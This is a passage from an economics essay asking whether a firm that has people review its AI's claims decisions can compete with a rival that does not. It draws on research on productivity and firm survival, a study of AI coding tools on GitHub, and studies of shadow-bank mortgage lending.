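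Competition removes inefficient firms in the long run. According to Syverson, studies of almost every country, period and industry find that more productive producers are more likely to survive. Some of the least productive plants in any year may therefore already be on their way to closing. Productivity differences also tend to fade. Regressing each producer's productivity on its own productivity a year earlier gives a coefficient of about 0.6 to 0.8, which implies that between a fifth and a half of a typical advantage or disadvantage remains after three years. A disadvantage caused by a review policy may last as long as the policy does, so it could do more damage than an equal disadvantage caused by a bad year.

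Most of this research measures output by revenue, so a high price can look like efficiency. Foster and colleagues found that physically efficient producers tend to charge less, and that the older studies had therefore understated how much both efficiency and demand affect survival. For the claims firm, this means that the cost of review threatens survival more than the older studies would suggest, but also that loyal customers protect it more.

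A small gap is most dangerous when it grows, which can happen if the rival reinvests its extra profit. When both firms have adjusted their fees, the rival earns about $1.5 million a year more. If it used this money to cut its costs by another 20 cents a claim each year and passed on the savings, the reviewing firm's $2.30 disadvantage under full pass-through would grow to $3.30 after five years, and its market share would fall to 34.1%. The reviewing firm could try to keep up by borrowing, but lenders may be reluctant to finance a firm that is losing customers.

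Learning from volume can make the gap grow faster. Suppose the rival's $40 cost falls by 5% when it handles twice as many claims as the reviewing firm, and by another 5% with each further doubling. It passes on the savings and gains more customers, which lowers its costs again. In the logit model, the reviewing firm's share eventually settles at about 26%. If each doubling lowered costs by 10% instead, its share would fall to just over 1%, so a fairly small difference in how much firms learn can greatly change the outcome.

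The reviewing firm may learn more from each claim, though, because its reviewers catch mistakes that the rival never notices. If it uses their corrections to improve its AI, it could reduce its error rate and eventually need fewer reviews. Whether volume or feedback matters more depends on the product and cannot be inferred from either firm's review costs.

Human review is hardest to sustain when products are nearly identical. If insurers regarded the two firms as interchangeable and the elasticity were −50, a $2.30 disadvantage would reduce the reviewing firm's share to 1%. The usual margin would be only 2%, or $1.00 on a $50 fee, so the firm could not absorb the $1.30 either without losing money on every claim. The pessimists' case is strongest in markets like this, unless buyers come to see reviewed and unreviewed decisions as different products.

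### More code, but not more users

Researchers can use software development to check whether faster work wins customers, because they can observe the code, the finished products and how many people use them. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who had started using an AI tool with similar developers who had been active in the same week a year earlier.

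The study covers three generations of tools. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, interactive agents write code alongside the developer, and autonomous agents complete whole tasks by themselves. The table gives the separate effects of the first two, 21 to 30 weeks after developers adopted them.

| Measure of output | Autocomplete | Interactive agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% |
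| Commits (saved sets of changes) | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% |

Together, the three generations raised commits by about 180%, the number of projects by 50% and releases by 30%. Autonomous agents could not release software, so the 30% comes from the other two generations. Developers who adopted Claude Code published 29% more releases, while those who adopted the other two interactive agents showed no measurable increase.

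The developers chose when to start using AI, and may have done so just as they were getting busier. To test this, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to two programming tools that do not use AI. One had no lasting effect on commits, and the other was followed by a 23% increase, far less than the 109% for interactive agents. Such timing is therefore unlikely to explain most of the increase in coding.

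They attribute the smaller effect on releases to the work that people still do between writing code and publishing it, including the review of pull requests. To describe this, they estimate an elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another and has nothing to do with customers' response to prices. A value of zero means that the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. Their estimate is 0.25, so extra code is of little use without extra human effort. In the standard formula for such a process, their estimates give:

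Output of a stage = (0.75 × *A*^−3 + 0.25 × *H*^−3)^(−1/3)

Here *A* is the material arriving from the previous stage and *H* is the human effort at this stage, and both equal 1 before AI. If *A* grew without limit while *H* stayed the same, the stage's output would rise by only 59%. Five such stages separate lines of code from releases, so even unlimited code would produce only about 9% more releases. Demirer and colleagues call their model highly stylised and fitted it only to the autocomplete results. The newer agents raised output at the middle stages by more than the model predicts, probably because they also do some of the work there.

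These results give the pessimists some support. If review is one of the stages that hold back releases, a firm that skips it could release more software than one that doesn't. But it would still have to test the software and manage its release. The study does not estimate how much of the delay comes from review alone, or compare teams that review their code with teams that don't.

Publishing more software did not bring in more users overall. New iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 by April 2026. New Chrome extensions rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to about 13,000. Yet total use of new products in their first three months stayed roughly level for iPhone and Android apps and fell for Chrome extensions. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings in that time rose from about 79% to 86%.

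The extra apps may have been poor, or users may not have found them among so many others, and Demirer and colleagues cannot tell which. Total use would also stay level if fast developers took users from slow ones, so individual firms may still have gained market share. The figures also leave out software that companies buy or build for their own use, which is more like claims handling than a phone app is.

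Average gains across all developers can be much smaller than gains among those who adopt a tool. *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026), a dataset covering 160,000 developers, estimates that AI writes 29% of Python functions in the United States and that this increases code contributions by only 3.6%. The two studies use different methods and cover different tools, so their figures are not directly comparable, but a forecast that applies the 180% to every firm in an industry may overstate the industry's output.

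Demand for claims handling is even more limited. The number of claims depends on storms, accidents and illness, and deciding them faster does not create more, so a firm can grow only by taking insurers from its competitors. Even if the rival without human review can decide three times as many claims an hour, most of that capacity will stand idle unless insurers care enough about price or speed to switch to it.

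### Mortgage lenders outside the banking rules

In American mortgage lending, some competitors took a large share of the market from others. Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2017), in *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks*, studied shadow banks, lenders that take no deposits and so escape much of the regulation that applies to ordinary banks. Shadow banks' share of new mortgages rose from roughly 30% in 2007 to 50% in 2015. About a quarter of their lending in 2015 came from fintech firms, which handle most of the application online. One of these, Quicken Loans, offered a mortgage with no human loan officer.

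Buchak and colleagues find that regulation explains more of the increase than automation does. After the financial crisis, banks faced stricter capital requirements, tougher supervision and many lawsuits. The researchers compared counties whose banks were more or less exposed to these changes. Banks lent less in the counties where their burden increased most, and shadow banks replaced part of the lost lending.

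To separate the causes of the growth, Buchak and colleagues built a model in which lenders differ in regulatory burden, convenience and cost. They used it to attribute about 60% of the growth to regulation, 30% to technology and the rest to other causes. Technology would then account for about six of the 20 percentage points that shadow banks gained. These percentages depend on the model, and were 55% for regulation and 35% for technology in an earlier version of the paper. On either estimate, attributing the whole gain to faster processing would overstate the effect of technology about threefold.

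The remaining six points still show that customers will pay for convenience. Fintech lenders gained market share while charging interest rates 0.14 to 0.16 percentage points higher than other lenders, or about $300 more in the first year on a $200,000 loan. Low prices cannot explain that gain, which probably came from an easier and quicker application. A firm that uses human review could therefore lose customers through delay even if it absorbed the whole cost of its reviewers. But the study did not separate the speed of a decision from the convenience of applying online, or measure how often a person checked the lenders' decisions.

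Banks lost a great deal of business when they had to follow rules that their competitors could avoid, and a firm that must review its decisions while its rivals need not is in roughly the same position. But banks still made half of all new mortgages after eight years. Capital requirements and lawsuits are also much heavier burdens than a few minutes of an employee's time, and they can stop a bank from lending to customers who were willing to use it.

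The government also helped shadow banks. They sold almost all their loans, mostly with guarantees from government agencies or government-sponsored companies such as Fannie Mae, so other institutions took on much of the risk that borrowers would not repay. A later paper, *Beyond the Balance Sheet Model of Banking* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2022), found that shadow banks replaced ordinary banks only in loans that were easy to sell. Banks kept the loans that lenders had to hold themselves. A claims firm without human review might likewise win most of the small routine claims, where insurers accept the risk of a mistake, and very few of the large ones, where insurers expect the firm to pay for its mistakes.
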